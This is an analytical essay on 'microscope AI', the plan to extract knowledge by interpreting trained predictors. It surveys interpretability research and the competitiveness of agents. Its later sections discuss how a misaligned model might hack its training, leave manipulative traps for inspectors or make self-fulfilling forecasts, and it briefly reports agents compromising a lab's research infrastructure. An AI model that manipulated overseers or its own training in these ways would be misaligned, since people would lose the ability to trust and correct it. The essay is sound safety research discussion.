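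None of this would help machine-learning researchers who needed a university job or promotion, because universities judged them largely on conference papers that beat the previous best result on a benchmark. *Distill* was supposed to make explanations and visualizations count toward an academic career. It published them with the interactive diagrams they needed, and it was set up as an academic journal.

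Olah's comments under the post show how hard this would be. He had recently asked researchers at leading groups what would make them care about interpretability, and almost all wanted it to help them improve their models, which it was not yet good at. His team had found neurons that detected three-dimensional curvature clustered in one part of InceptionV1, and concluded that adding neurons there might help with that ability. Somebody else had got much better results by adding layers at random and trying a dozen other changes.

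In the same discussion, Byrnes distinguished understanding what a particular trained model has learned from understanding why one way of designing and training models works better than another. He expected the field to make progress on understanding design and training by default, because researchers who understood them would outcompete those who didn't. He thought studying what a particular model has learned, which microscope AI depends on, would need people like Olah to keep pushing for it.

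Matthew Barnett raised the objection about incentives within weeks of the post, in issue 72 of the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research. Barnett thought interpretability tools were the best available guess at how to avoid deceptive AI, and was most excited about auditing and feedback. Barnett found microscope AI less promising because it would "predictably" involve restructuring a whole field's incentives, but added that this opinion might change if people could somehow coordinate the development of these technologies.

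In a review a year later, Filan was more sympathetic to the plan but no more confident. Filan liked the argument that interpretability would become relatively more accessible to small groups as the largest models grew. Filan considered *Distill* an interesting step, but thought ambitious researchers still got too little reward for their effort compared with other work. Filan asked for a detailed account of what would change the field, ideally by methods that would work only if the change was a good idea, and hoped to know the results in five years or so.

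Part of the answer came on 2 July 2021, when *Distill* announced a hiatus of at least a year, in a statement that Olah and Cammarata helped to write (Distill, 2021). The journal had looked like a modest success at first. By August 2018, over a million people had read its 12 papers, which averaged 23 citations each (Distill, 2018). But its editors were volunteers with other jobs, and helping an author with a single article could take them 20 to 80 hours. By 2021 they were burnt out and no longer believed the theory behind the journal. They had concluded that open-minded institutions took good work seriously wherever it appeared, while *Distill*'s status as a journal did not sway conservative ones. They thought the main obstacles for authors were the effort such articles took and the rare combination of scientific and design skills they required.

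The hiatus is now indefinite, according to Distill's home page, and Topos Institute's *Distilling Research at Scale* (2025) found no successor. This is very direct evidence against the plan, since the people who ran the journal concluded that its central mechanism didn't work, but it isn't evidence that interpretability itself failed. Olah continued that work at Anthropic, which also builds agents and so has an obvious reason to audit them and much less reason to replace them.

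### Cheap to train, unknown cost to read

Hubinger's 2020 paper separates two questions that earlier discussion had combined. Training competitiveness is whether a team with a reasonable lead could use a method without losing that lead. Performance competitiveness is whether the finished system would do the jobs people want advanced AI for. Hubinger argues that a proposal has to be competitive as well as safe, because doing nothing would also avoid causing a catastrophe but wouldn't help anyone.

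He thought microscope AI had a good start on training, because he took GPT-2 as a sign that powerful predictors would be competitive to train. He didn't know how much work it would take to extract what they had learned, which would depend on the quality of the interpretability tools. A predictor can't serve as a microscope until that work is done, so it is hard to say that microscope AI would take little work overall.

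Performance was "perhaps the biggest question mark". Microscopes are poor at tasks that need fine motor control, or many small decisions that would be too expensive to hire a person to make. They might do well at tasks that need a few very good decisions, and his examples were running a company and doing AI research. Keeping a person involved costs little in those cases, and customers might even pay extra for it, for instance because people find it easier to negotiate with other people.

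To illustrate how much this distinction matters, suppose researchers spend 2,000 hours reading out what a model has learned. At $50 an hour, that costs $100,000.

- **One large decision.** A drug company uses the findings to decide which disease to work on. Its staff spend another 400 hours on the decision, so the total is $120,000. That is trivial beside the cost of developing a drug.
- **A million small ones.** A retailer uses the findings to decide which customers to offer a discount, a million times a day. If a person spends 30 seconds on each decision, the retailer needs about 8,300 hours of work a day, or more than 1,000 full-time staff. Each decision costs about 42 cents, even before the cost of reading the model. If a good decision is worth two cents, the retailer will use software.

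The retailer can avoid the second problem if the researchers can turn what they found into a simple rule. The retailer can then put the rule into an ordinary program, and the original $100,000 comes to less than three hundredths of a cent per decision over a year. Hubinger had something like this in mind when he wrote that microscopes might give people the knowledge to build other systems safely. But this only works if the knowledge fits into a program that people can write and check, and people are most likely to need an enormous network when the knowledge doesn't fit into one.

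### What people had built by late 2026

The leading companies in the field chose agents. According to *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, companies are trying to make their AIs more agentic because it makes business sense and their users want it, which is much the same reason Gwern gave. The page is part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky co-wrote.

AI research is a good test of the objection because Hubinger had named it as a job that microscopes might do well. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some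 researchers were using up to $23,000 worth of agents a day, and that OpenAI still regarded people as central to AI development.

Longer tasks needed more supervision. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours required at least one human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, which covers figures up to July.

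Hubinger's example now looks only half right. AI research does involve a few large decisions, such as what to investigate next, and people were still making many of them in 2026. But it also involves a lot of checking, coding and waiting, which agents can take over without anyone first understanding what the agents have learned. A microscope might still improve the large decisions, but it would not do this other work, which researchers were clearly willing to pay for.

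The Navier–Stokes result counts more heavily against microscopes, because there the agents produced knowledge. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wondered for roughly 90 years whether a smooth flow could break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can. About 10,000 autonomous agents found the proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, and they took 88 hours, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026). If all of them ran the whole time, they did 880,000 hours of work, which would take one person 440 years at 2,000 hours a year.

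Nobody had to look inside the model to get this knowledge. OpenAI published a written proof, along with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Inspecting the model might not have revealed the proof, because a microscope shows what a network learned during training, and the agents had to search for a proof that wasn't in any textbook. Gwern made the same point about AlphaGo.

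How much the agents were given to start with is in dispute. According to Scientific American, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took on the problem after learning of a method that he and Levent Alpöge were using on a related one. OpenAI denied the allegations. Even if Buckmaster is right, the agents still output the knowledge as text.

Mathematics suits agents unusually well, because a computer can check a proof, so nobody has to trust whoever wrote it. There is no such check for a claim about the cause of Alzheimer's disease. Someone who gets such a claim from an agent may want to know what it is based on, and looking inside the model could help a great deal.

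### A competitor that isn't an agent

Google DeepMind's hurricane model is an exception to Gwern's argument. It predicts a storm's path and strength but takes no action, and people decide how to act on its forecasts. It is still competitive. There are few storms, each forecast matters a great deal, and nobody needs an answer within microseconds, so keeping people involved is only a small disadvantage. These are the conditions in which Hubinger thought microscopes might compete.

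A weather model is valuable for its forecasts. A meteorologist might one day examine its internals to learn something new about storms, which would make it a microscope as well, but forecasters can use it without waiting for that. Microscope AI therefore competes not only with agents but also with plain predictors, whose users read the output without studying the internals. People discussing the idea in 2019 mostly overlooked this second competitor. Even people with good reasons to avoid agents still need a reason to do the extra work of interpreting the model.

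### Could anyone hold back?

Olah's prediction about the default path was correct. Companies that were free to choose built agents, and the prospect of understanding a model was not enough to make any of them give up agents. This doesn't show that microscopes lost a fair comparison with agents, since no leading company seems to have made one.

His second scenario, in which a coalition with a long lead holds back, remains mostly untested. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, as Help Net Security reports. In September its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*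 (Kahn, 2026). So a leading company can pause when it is worried enough, but two weeks is much shorter than the "quite some time" that evhub had in mind, and OpenAI was not using the pause to switch to microscopes.

Binding rules would affect Gwern's argument more than a voluntary pause would, because the argument depends on competition. If no company could sell agents, none would lose customers by refusing to build them, which is roughly the exception Barnett allowed. But companies could still sell forecasts and answers, which take less work to produce than reading a network does. A coalition that stopped building agents would also need interpretability tools ready to use, or it would have no way to find out what its powerful predictor had learned.

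## Can what a powerful model knows be read out of it?

Olah thought people could understand even a powerful network very thoroughly, and evhub calls this belief one of the biggest differences between Olah and many others in AI safety.

### A network turned into code

Olah compared the task to running a compiler backwards. A compiler translates source code, which people can read, into the basic instructions that a computer carries out. An engineer who has only those instructions can sometimes work out a readable program that does the same thing. Olah thought people could do this with a trained network too, although no one wrote the network as source code first. The resulting program might be enormous, and his example was the Linux kernel, the tens of millions of lines of code at the core of the Linux operating system.

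Programmers maintain the kernel even though probably none of them has read all of it. They can do this because its parts have separate jobs, so somebody fixing the code for a sound card can ignore the code that divides up memory. A biologist might likewise look up what a network had learned about Alzheimer's disease without reading everything else, provided what it learned on that subject is reasonably separate from the rest.

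Olah's intuition was that networks seem to learn meaningful features. He thought people could understand all of them with enough effort, if necessary by inspecting every neuron. Much other interpretability research tried only to approximate what a network does in particular cases. Elhage and colleagues later compared their work on language models to recovering source code from a compiled program. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes their comparison at length.

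Ben Pace called the idea "breathtakingly ambitious and incredibly useful", but pointed out that readable code is not necessarily secure code. The difference matters a great deal to a company that wants to release an agent, but less to somebody who only wants to know what the network has learned about proteins.

### What would count as faithful?

Olah said the code would be faithful to the network. In the comments under evhub's post, Wei Dai asked whether that meant the code would give exactly the same output as the network for every input or only capture the important elements. Dai thought an exact match was impossible, because a network calculates with smoothly varying numbers while code like the Linux kernel works in discrete steps. Dai also wasn't sure how a looser match could work.

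Gabriel Goh of the Clarity team answered that faithfulness is a matter of degree. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so Goh did not expect identical outputs. Goh's working definition of a faithful network was a readable one that could replace the original with no loss of final accuracy. This allowed people to round the network's weights (the numbers that set the strength of its connections) and delete any that made no difference to accuracy, but not to settle for a readable approximation. Goh also thought people could follow numerical code perfectly well, citing SIFT, a hand-designed method for finding distinctive points in a picture. When Dai suggested trying the idea on a toy network of 100 neurons, Goh replied that the team was already working through a fairly sophisticated vision model.

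Goh's definition is practical, but accuracy is a crude test of whether two networks have learned the same things. If two networks each label 700 out of 1,000 photographs correctly but fail on different ones, they are equally accurate yet disagree about 600. An average can also hide the loss of rare knowledge that people using a microscope might care about. If one sentence in 100,000 concerns a rare disease, a replacement network could lose everything the original had learned about that disease and still score almost the same.

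Also, the definition's only difficult requirement is that the replacement be readable, since an exact copy of the network would be a perfect drop-in replacement that nobody can read.

### Clear, confused, clear again, alien

Olah liked to use a graph to show how he expected interpretability to change as models grew stronger. Very simple models are easy to read. For example, in a linear regression that predicts house prices, a single number gives the price added by each extra square metre. Somewhat stronger models are much messier. Olah's theory was that they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need, so they use confused ones. Still stronger models have room for the proper concepts and become clearer again. He expected models to keep getting clearer until roughly human-level performance, after which their concepts would remain crisp but become increasingly alien to people.

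As evidence, the post mentions that Olah found InceptionV1 easier to interpret than AlexNet, an older and weaker image classifier. He had a general impression that better models had clearer concepts, but the post names only this pair. The two networks differ in design as well as strength, so the comparison can't show which difference made InceptionV1 easier to interpret.

Filan found this evidence weak for another reason. Strong image classifiers appear to use nearly human concepts, but researchers can't reason about a concept with much confidence if they don't know how the network constructs it. Feature Visualization, the technique Olah had worked on, also produces bizarre, unrecognizable images if the search covers a wide enough range of pictures. This suggested to Filan that researchers had not really understood what the neurons represent.

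Rohin Shah, who edited the Alignment Newsletter, had reached a similar view in 2019 without knowing Olah's. In an interview with the research group AI Impacts, Shah guessed that AI systems would become easier to interpret as they began to use the concepts people use. He expected much more intelligent systems to find better concepts that were alien to people, but thought a system ten times as intelligent as a person would probably still use understandable ones. People could then leave the job of understanding even stronger systems to that system. Shah was also guessing, and offered no measurements.

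Hubinger similarly suggested that interpretability fell at the far end of the graph only because the reader was an unaided person, and that a person with AI assistance might find models as readable as before, or more so. This could well work, but the assistant would have to explain alien concepts honestly and in terms a person can follow. Yudkowsky's objection to Karnofsky's tools was about this kind of explanation.

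Ofer asked where on the graph Olah would put AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself. It had to be past human performance, but it might be close to the crisp peak or far out among the alien abstractions. Olah replied that he could only speculate wildly without studying the program. He supposed it had abstractions no human player had, but said the same was true even of ordinary vision models until somebody spent a long time studying them. He hoped people could understand AlphaGo Zero's abstractions with effort. He described the falling part of the curve as ideas that are "extremely useful if you can internalize them" but take more and more work to understand.

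So by "alien" Olah meant that an idea would take a lot of work to read, not that it couldn't be read. Those are also the ideas that someone using a microscope would most want, because people don't already have them. But a network could also reveal something new using only familiar concepts. For instance, it might connect a well-known gene to a well-known symptom, and a person could understand that connection at once.

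### From pictures to words

Olah often heard people concede that he was making progress on vision models but object that "models with X are different", where X might be language, planning, reinforcement learning, very large size or the lack of visual features. He considered this a reasonable concern, more so for some values of X than others, and admitted that his approach might stop making progress.

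He replied that in 2013 nobody expected this much progress on vision models, and many people thought it was impossible to really understand them. If critics moved on to a harder kind of model after each success, he said, they would underestimate how tractable the problem was. He also said that his first three or so years of trying to understand networks produced many dead ends, and that after DeepDream he needed about two more years to work out how to use it as a scientific tool. He added that beauty probably motivated him more than optimism did.

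This is a fair warning against giving up early, but it isn't evidence about language models. A person can see at once that the pictures that activate a neuron all contain wheels, but can't see as quickly what a long list of text passages has in common.

For several years the evidence favoured the critics. In 2023 Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* described a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Such a neuron is called polysemantic because it seems to have several unrelated functions. Anthropic's raters also scored neurons out of 14 for how well they could interpret them, and the median score was 0. A project at OpenAI the same year found about 1.7% of a model's neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

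Vision models had polysemantic neurons too, as Olah, Cammarata and their co-authors had acknowledged in 2020 in *Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits*. They had usually found a simple explanation for a mysterious neuron, but not always. One neuron in InceptionV1 responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

The leading explanation was superposition, the theory that a network that runs out of neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same ones, combining those that rarely interfere with each other. If so, the mix of concepts in a neuron reveals almost nothing about how the network works, since the network could have combined them in many other ways. Researchers responded by training a second network, often a sparse autoencoder, to separate the mixture into more meaningful features. They then studied those features, whereas Olah had planned to inspect the network neuron by neuron.

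### Cammarata changes his mind

In October 2026 Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field, himself included, had been wrong about this. He had helped find the circuit that introduced superposition to the field, in which the network seemed to store information about cars in neurons for dogs. He now says that nothing later in the network reads that information back out, and that he knows of no other published example. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, he also found a simpler explanation for the neuron for cats and cars, which is that it responds to a V shape that both share.

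His best evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. When he and his colleagues first studied the network, they could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. He then added improvements that others had since developed to help deep networks learn, without changing the network's size or training data. In the new version, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

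He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly legible. A small version has one neuron for many kinds of car, while a large version has separate neurons for particular cars. This fits poorly with Olah's explanation that networks in the confused stage lacked capacity. If that were the reason, the smallest versions should have been the most confused, but they were only less specific. The result also suggests that InceptionV1 might have been clearer than AlexNet because of its design rather than its strength.

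Cammarata then turned to language models. A neuron's output can be positive or negative, and he assesses each "pole" separately. In Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function and another 7% have two related functions. He and his colleagues do not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4%. He reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters. Many neurons that had seemed to do unrelated things turned out to have developed new uses from earlier ones. One began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

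These figures come from preliminary audits, and Cammarata warns that they depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak responses the auditor includes. Counting poles separately also inflates the total, because a neuron that does one job when its output is positive and an unrelated one when it is negative counts as two clean poles. But even a much stricter count would be far above the 1.7% of 2023.

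Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a technical paper Goodfire published the following month, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This "mixture of experts" model contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token (a word or part of a word) to only a few of them. For each token, the researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the chosen experts. The model's loss, which measures its prediction errors, rose by only 2.9%.

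This resembles Goh's test of a drop-in replacement, and the model nearly passes. But different neurons matter for each token, so researchers can't discard 92% of the network and read the rest.

Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents run experiments on neurons and describe the neurons in words. A judge who read a description could tell passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. That test is fairly easy for many neurons. If a neuron fires on passages about Colorado, for example, hardly any random passages will fit its description. A harder test was to switch a neuron off and replace it with a simulation based on its description. The simulation repaired 73% of the repairable damage, but it was tested only where the neuron fired strongly.

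Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, reached similar conclusions in other models. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, they looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to a question about a password-cracking tool and to another about the fourth Gospel. In both cases it contributes the name "John", for John the Ripper and John the evangelist, which makes the pairing look less arbitrary. An automated description of what activates this neuron had not mentioned John. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

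These results considerably weaken the objection that only vision models can be read. Language was the most important domain for microscope AI because people have recorded so much about subjects like medicine and history in text.

### A label is not yet knowledge

Filan had already raised a more general doubt about Olah's curve. A network might use concepts that people would easily understand and still be very hard to read. Neuroscientists, for example, share other people's concepts but can't recover the details of those concepts from a brain's wiring and chemistry.

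The comparison exaggerates the difficulty, because a network is much easier to study than a brain. Researchers can see every number in it, switch off any neuron and run the same sentence through it as often as they like. But Filan was right that finding clear concepts is only part of the work, because knowing that a neuron responds to the Titanic doesn't show what information the model contains about it.

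The "John" neuron has the same limitation. It supplies a name, but the link between that name and the Gospel must involve other parts of the model. Shone and Dunlap found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. They conclude that facts are distributed but still readable. This is the most relevant finding for a microscope, although it concerns facts that the researchers already knew, and unknown facts would be harder to read out.

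In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap studied models that other researchers had trained to forget dangerous facts about cybersecurity. Most of the training methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and examining individual neurons helped to show how. This gives some support for looking inside models, since they can contain knowledge that doesn't appear in their answers, as microscope AI assumes.

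Reading knowledge out of a model also requires following information as it moves between neurons. In most language models, every layer reads from and adds to a shared list of numbers called the residual stream. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that models compress many features together in the residual stream but keep their neurons fairly clean, partly because compressing features everywhere would create too much interference. If this is correct, researchers may understand two neurons well and still have trouble working out what one passes to the other. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which makes this problem look more manageable.

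*Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford thought Cammarata's essay was little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the overall picture much. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works. Cammarata himself said that some people had taken his claims too far.

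They were speaking in October, before the two technical papers appeared. Those papers weaken Potts's complaint considerably, because they contain experiments that others can repeat. Hilton's objection still applies. If understanding a model means writing out the program it runs, then a list of what its neurons respond to is more like an index than source code. For microscope AI, a biologist needs more than an index but less than the whole program.

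### How many years would it take?

Filan's other main doubt was about the labour involved. By the time of the 2019 review, Olah's team had published detailed work on the inside of a vision model, but they had done it by manually inspecting neurons and weights, which Filan did not expect to scale.

Figures from Gemma 3, a family of open language models, give an idea of the work involved. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each model needs to process a token without its loss rising by more than 2.9%. The smallest model, with 270 million parameters, needs about 14,000, or 37.9% of its neurons. The largest, with 27 billion parameters, needs about 286,000, or 21.5%. These figures imply totals of about 37,000 neurons in the smallest model and 1.33 million in the largest.

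Suppose a researcher spends half an hour on each neuron and works 2,000 hours a year. The small model would take about nine years and the large one about 330. If each neuron also has 20 important connections, and each takes five minutes to check, checking them all in the large model would take another 1,100 years.

Filan was right that a few people can't do this by hand. But 330 people could do the 330 years of work in one year, at a cost of about $33 million if they were paid $50 an hour. A rich company could pay for that if it wanted the knowledge enough. It would need to be sure it had chosen the right model, because competitors would probably release a better one before the year was over.

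AI has greatly reduced the human labour required. In 2023 OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* presented GPT-4's explanations of every neuron in GPT-2. OpenAI called them imperfect, and the 1.7% figure shows how far they were from a full account of a model. By November 2026, agents were running experiments on neurons as well as describing them. This largely answers Filan's point about inspecting neurons by hand. People still have to decide how far to trust the agents' descriptions, of which they can check only a small sample.

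A more basic objection is that any network worth studying may be too large for anyone to understand, even if labeling its neurons is cheap. If an agent writes 20 words about each of 1.33 million neurons, it produces about 27 million words, as much as 300 long books. Anyone who condenses them enough to read has to leave something out, and the omitted part might be what made the network better than a person.

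People search the kernel instead of memorising it, which suggests they could search a network the same way. That works well when the answer to a question depends on a few parts of the network, but badly when the network predicts a disease by adding up 10,000 weak clues. The most accurate explanation of that prediction may be the full list of clues.

The figures from inneratom-ai make this harder to dismiss. In every ordinary (not mixture-of-experts) family tested, larger models need more neurons for each token, though a smaller share of their total. The number rises about twentyfold from the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, sixfold in Qwen3 and only 1.4-fold in Granite, whose models differ less in size. Many of those neurons probably do routine work such as grammar, which a biologist could ignore. But someone still has to separate them from the rest, and the large model needs 286,000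 neurons for a single token, which is too many for a person to sort by reading.

The choice of model matters too. Goodfire left out one part of the Qwen model that is always active. When inneratom-ai included it, the share of active neurons kept under Goodfire's rule rose from about 8% to about 18%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent neatness came from how the models sort tokens before the neurons receive them.

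### Which parts of the curve have people tested?

Nobody has measured Olah's whole curve on language models, but some evidence supports the rise towards clarity. In 2023, raters couldn't interpret the median neuron in a small model, whereas Cammarata finds most neurons in large modern models legible. However, as he points out, the tools also improved greatly over those years, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the change is due to stronger models. Larger models also use a smaller share of their neurons, which fits Olah's prediction, though those neurons aren't necessarily easy to understand.

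Cammarata's experiment with InceptionV1 is the best test of why weaker models seem confused, and it goes against Olah's explanation, but it only covers vision. A similar experiment on language would train the same design at many sizes and have the same judges assess the neurons with the same tools.

Researchers have barely tested the alien part of the curve. Cammarata's results show no sign of a decline in readability for models with trillions of parameters, but models that large aren't necessarily superhuman. The published studies also used open models, and testingthewaters regrets that outsiders don't know whether the methods work on the leading companies' own systems. The agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem would be a much better test than Llama-3.1-8B.

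Even with access to those agents, researchers could miss an alien concept. Some of the 2 to 4% of poles that nobody understands might represent one, or they might be noise. An agent that has to describe a neuron in ordinary English may also choose the nearest human concept. If that description predicts the neuron's behaviour nearly as well as the alien concept would, the neuron will count as readable even though the description leaves out what people didn't already know.

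## Is a powerful model safe to study if nobody deploys it?

Microscope AI avoids only the dangers of deployment. People still have to train a network before they can study it, and AI can cause harm before it is deployed. In 2026, for instance, OpenAI discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The safety case for microscope AI is that a network trained only to predict data is much less likely to do anything like this.

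### Why predictors seemed safer

Olah saw extra accident concerns in agents trained by reinforcement learning but did not list them. In the comments under evhub's post, Byrnes gave a reason why predictors might be safer. An agent has to choose its outputs for their consequences, but a predictor doesn't. For example, a robot can't vacuum a floor without modelling what will happen when it turns its wheels. A predictor can still be wrong, but it isn't manipulating anyone if nothing in it chooses outputs for their effect on people.

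Hubinger called this property myopia, and in 2020 defined a myopic model as one that determines its output by some fixed standard, while a non-myopic model determines it by the output's consequences. Suppose a system announces a forecast *p*, the outcome is *y*, and *L*(*p*, *y*) measures the error. A myopic system chooses the *p* that minimizes the expected error, taking *y* as given. A non-myopic system minimizes the expected value of *L*(*p*, *y*(*p*)), where *y*(*p*) is the outcome after people have heard the forecast, so it can reduce its error by changing the world to fit the forecast.

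Byrnes originally wanted a system that does not model the consequences of its outputs. That is probably too strict for a very capable predictor, because a model trained on financial news will learn that published forecasts move prices. In the discussion of an earlier post, *Self-supervised learning and manipulative predictions*, Byrnes accepted that a system might model such effects incidentally, as long as it did not use the information. This looser requirement is more realistic but harder to check, because an inspector has to find out both whether the model has learned about these effects and how it uses that information.

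Users of microscope AI read the model's internals, so safety also requires that nothing in the system shapes those internals to influence the users.

### Is the training safe?

A microscope needs training like any other model, so Ofer advised using only safe training procedures rather than training arbitrarily capable models and relying on how people would use them.

Byrnes was generally optimistic that a solution existed. Byrnes had argued in *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety* that systems trained to fill in hidden parts of their data could, under certain constraints, become safe, unambitious oracles. But Byrnes considered it an open question whether any safe procedure would produce a rich model of the world.

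Byrnes half-jokingly proposed burying the computer in an underground bunker and training the model under homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it. When training finished, engineers would cut the power, dig the computer out and inspect the model. Even then, Byrnes warned, an ambitious misaligned system might have left manipulative booby traps on its hard drive for the inspectors.

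Byrnes did not explain how a system would set such a trap, and it would be difficult. The training program adjusts the network's numbers, so the network can't write a message into them directly. It would have to behave during training in a way that led the program to store the misleading material, which safety researchers call gradient hacking. It would also have to predict fairly well how people would interpret those numbers. This seems far-fetched for a model that recognises dogs, but less so for one trained on most of the published research on interpretability.

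### The Predict-O-Matic

A predictor can also influence people without planning to. About two weeks before evhub's post, the safety researcher Abram Demski illustrated this in *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, a short story about a forecasting system set up to be as accurate as possible.

The system's forecasts soon begin to shape events. If it predicts that stocks will rise, people buy them and they rise. Many people vote according to its predictions. Any of several forecasts might come true if the system announced it, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which one it should give. The system might come to favour outcomes that are easy to predict. One character thinks of George Orwell's image of a boot stamping on a human face forever, which would happen here only because it is predictable.

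The story also considers people who bet on forecasts. Someone who can cause an unlikely event, such as a flood of jelly beans in the streets, has a reason to bet on it first. Finally, the story describes a cluster of connections inside the Predict-O-Matic that thinks strategically. The learning program keeps the cluster because it usually produces useful information, but the cluster occasionally sacrifices a little accuracy to pursue its own goals.

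*Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World (Predict-O-Matic Problems)* collects real cases of most of these effects. Forecasts can prevent the outcomes they predict as well as cause them. In the summer of 2014, one forecast put the number of Ebola cases at up to 1.4 million by early 2015 if nobody intervened, and it helped bring about the international response that kept the number far lower.

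### A forecaster that drifts

John_Maxwell (2019) replied to the story in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, arguing that a predictor would not look for self-fulfilling forecasts by default. A stock analyst might realise that publishing a column will move the price, and search for a column that will still be true after people have read it. But somebody would have to build that extra step into a machine. An ordinary predictor can't take its own forecast into account, because it hasn't made the forecast yet.

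Vanessa Kosoy answered in the comments with a small mathematical example that has two possible outcomes, A and B. If the system predicts A, then A happens 99% of the time and B 1% of the time. If it predicts B, then B always happens. The system doesn't account for the effect of its predictions on the outcome. It treats B's frequency as fixed, estimates it from experience and predicts B at that rate.

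Let *f* be the share of forecasts that are B. The share of outcomes that are B will then be

*f* + 0.01(1 − *f*)

which is always slightly more than *f*, unless *f* is already 1. If the system starts with *f* = 50%, it sees B 50.5% of the time and raises its estimate. Each full adjustment removes a hundredth of the remaining forecasts of A. After 69 adjustments A is down to about 25%, and after 460 it is down to about half a per cent. In the end, the system always predicts B and is always right.

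No part of this system has a goal or a concept of itself, yet the system has eliminated A from the world. John_Maxwell's follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, describes a similar case. People repeatedly ask a system the same question, and it takes its earlier answers into account each time until it happens to give one that stays true after people hear it.

Kosoy's example requires a loop in which the system makes a forecast, people react, and the system learns from the result. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, pointed out that the loop disappears if people train a model on a fixed dataset and then freeze it, because the model's forecasts can't affect the data it learns from. Hubinger described training a microscope this way, so the Predict-O-Matic is mostly a warning about oracles.

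A team could easily recreate the feedback loop, though. In an example from Byrnes, researchers ask a system to complete a sentence about a promising material for solar cells, then train it on articles about whatever material it names. This is a sensible way to help it answer more detailed questions later, but its outputs now determine its training data, and some materials may have a more predictable literature than others.

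### Who gets the credit for a manipulation?

Demski's essay *Partial Agency* explains why ordinary training might discourage manipulation even when a model could influence its own data. Suppose a network can make a later question easier by answering an earlier one slightly worse. The worse answer adds 0.1 to its error and the easier question removes 1.0, so its total error falls by 0.9.

In reinforcement learning, the program tracks how useful a strategy is over time, so it can strengthen the trick. In supervised learning, the program compares each answer with the correct one and scores each question separately. Training therefore blames the 0.1 on the parts of the network that gave the worse first answer, and credits the parts that answered the later question well, whether or not they helped make it easy. Over time, parts that don't make the sacrifice should replace those that do.

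Olah did not offer a mechanism to support his opinion about reinforcement learning. Demski's argument provides one, though he presented it as a rough intuition and asked whether anyone could make it formal.

He also saw a large exception to the argument about credit, which doesn't rule out mesa-optimizers. If the network contains one, a single coherent structure may handle both questions and get the credit for both. That structure could also answer every training question honestly while having other aims.

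Byrnes also worried about simple mistakes in reasoning. Suppose a system thinks answer X is likely and later event Y is unlikely, then learns that giving answer X would cause Y. It should raise its estimate of Y. If it lowers its estimate of X instead, it has chosen its answer partly for the answer's effects. People often make this kind of mistake, and Byrnes saw no way to guarantee that a machine never would. A commenter objected that training corrects answers that are locally wrong, whatever reasoning led to them. This correction should remove frequent errors, but perhaps not those that rarely come up in training.

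### Telling the system almost nothing

Gurkenglas suggested making a microscope safe by putting as little information into it as possible, because a system with no information about humans can't design an attack specifically for them. People usually want a system to be safe in case it is misaligned, and useful in case it isn't. Gurkenglas noted that even a misaligned microscope can be useful, because an accurate picture of its surroundings helps a system pursue almost any goal. People could therefore still take as much information out of it as possible.

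For example, people could look for the simplest abstract game that takes general intelligence to play well. Gurkenglas suggested Nomic, a game in which the players change the rules as they go. People would train a system to play it, then study the system's insides to learn about AI design.

Byrnes replied that this might be safer but would make the system "dramatically less useful", because a system that has learned only Nomic knows nothing about Alzheimer's disease. Byrnes added that the system might still work out a good deal about the world by observing its own algorithm. Gurkenglas had partly anticipated this second point and accepted that the system might guess that somebody was studying it and perhaps even deduce the laws of physics.

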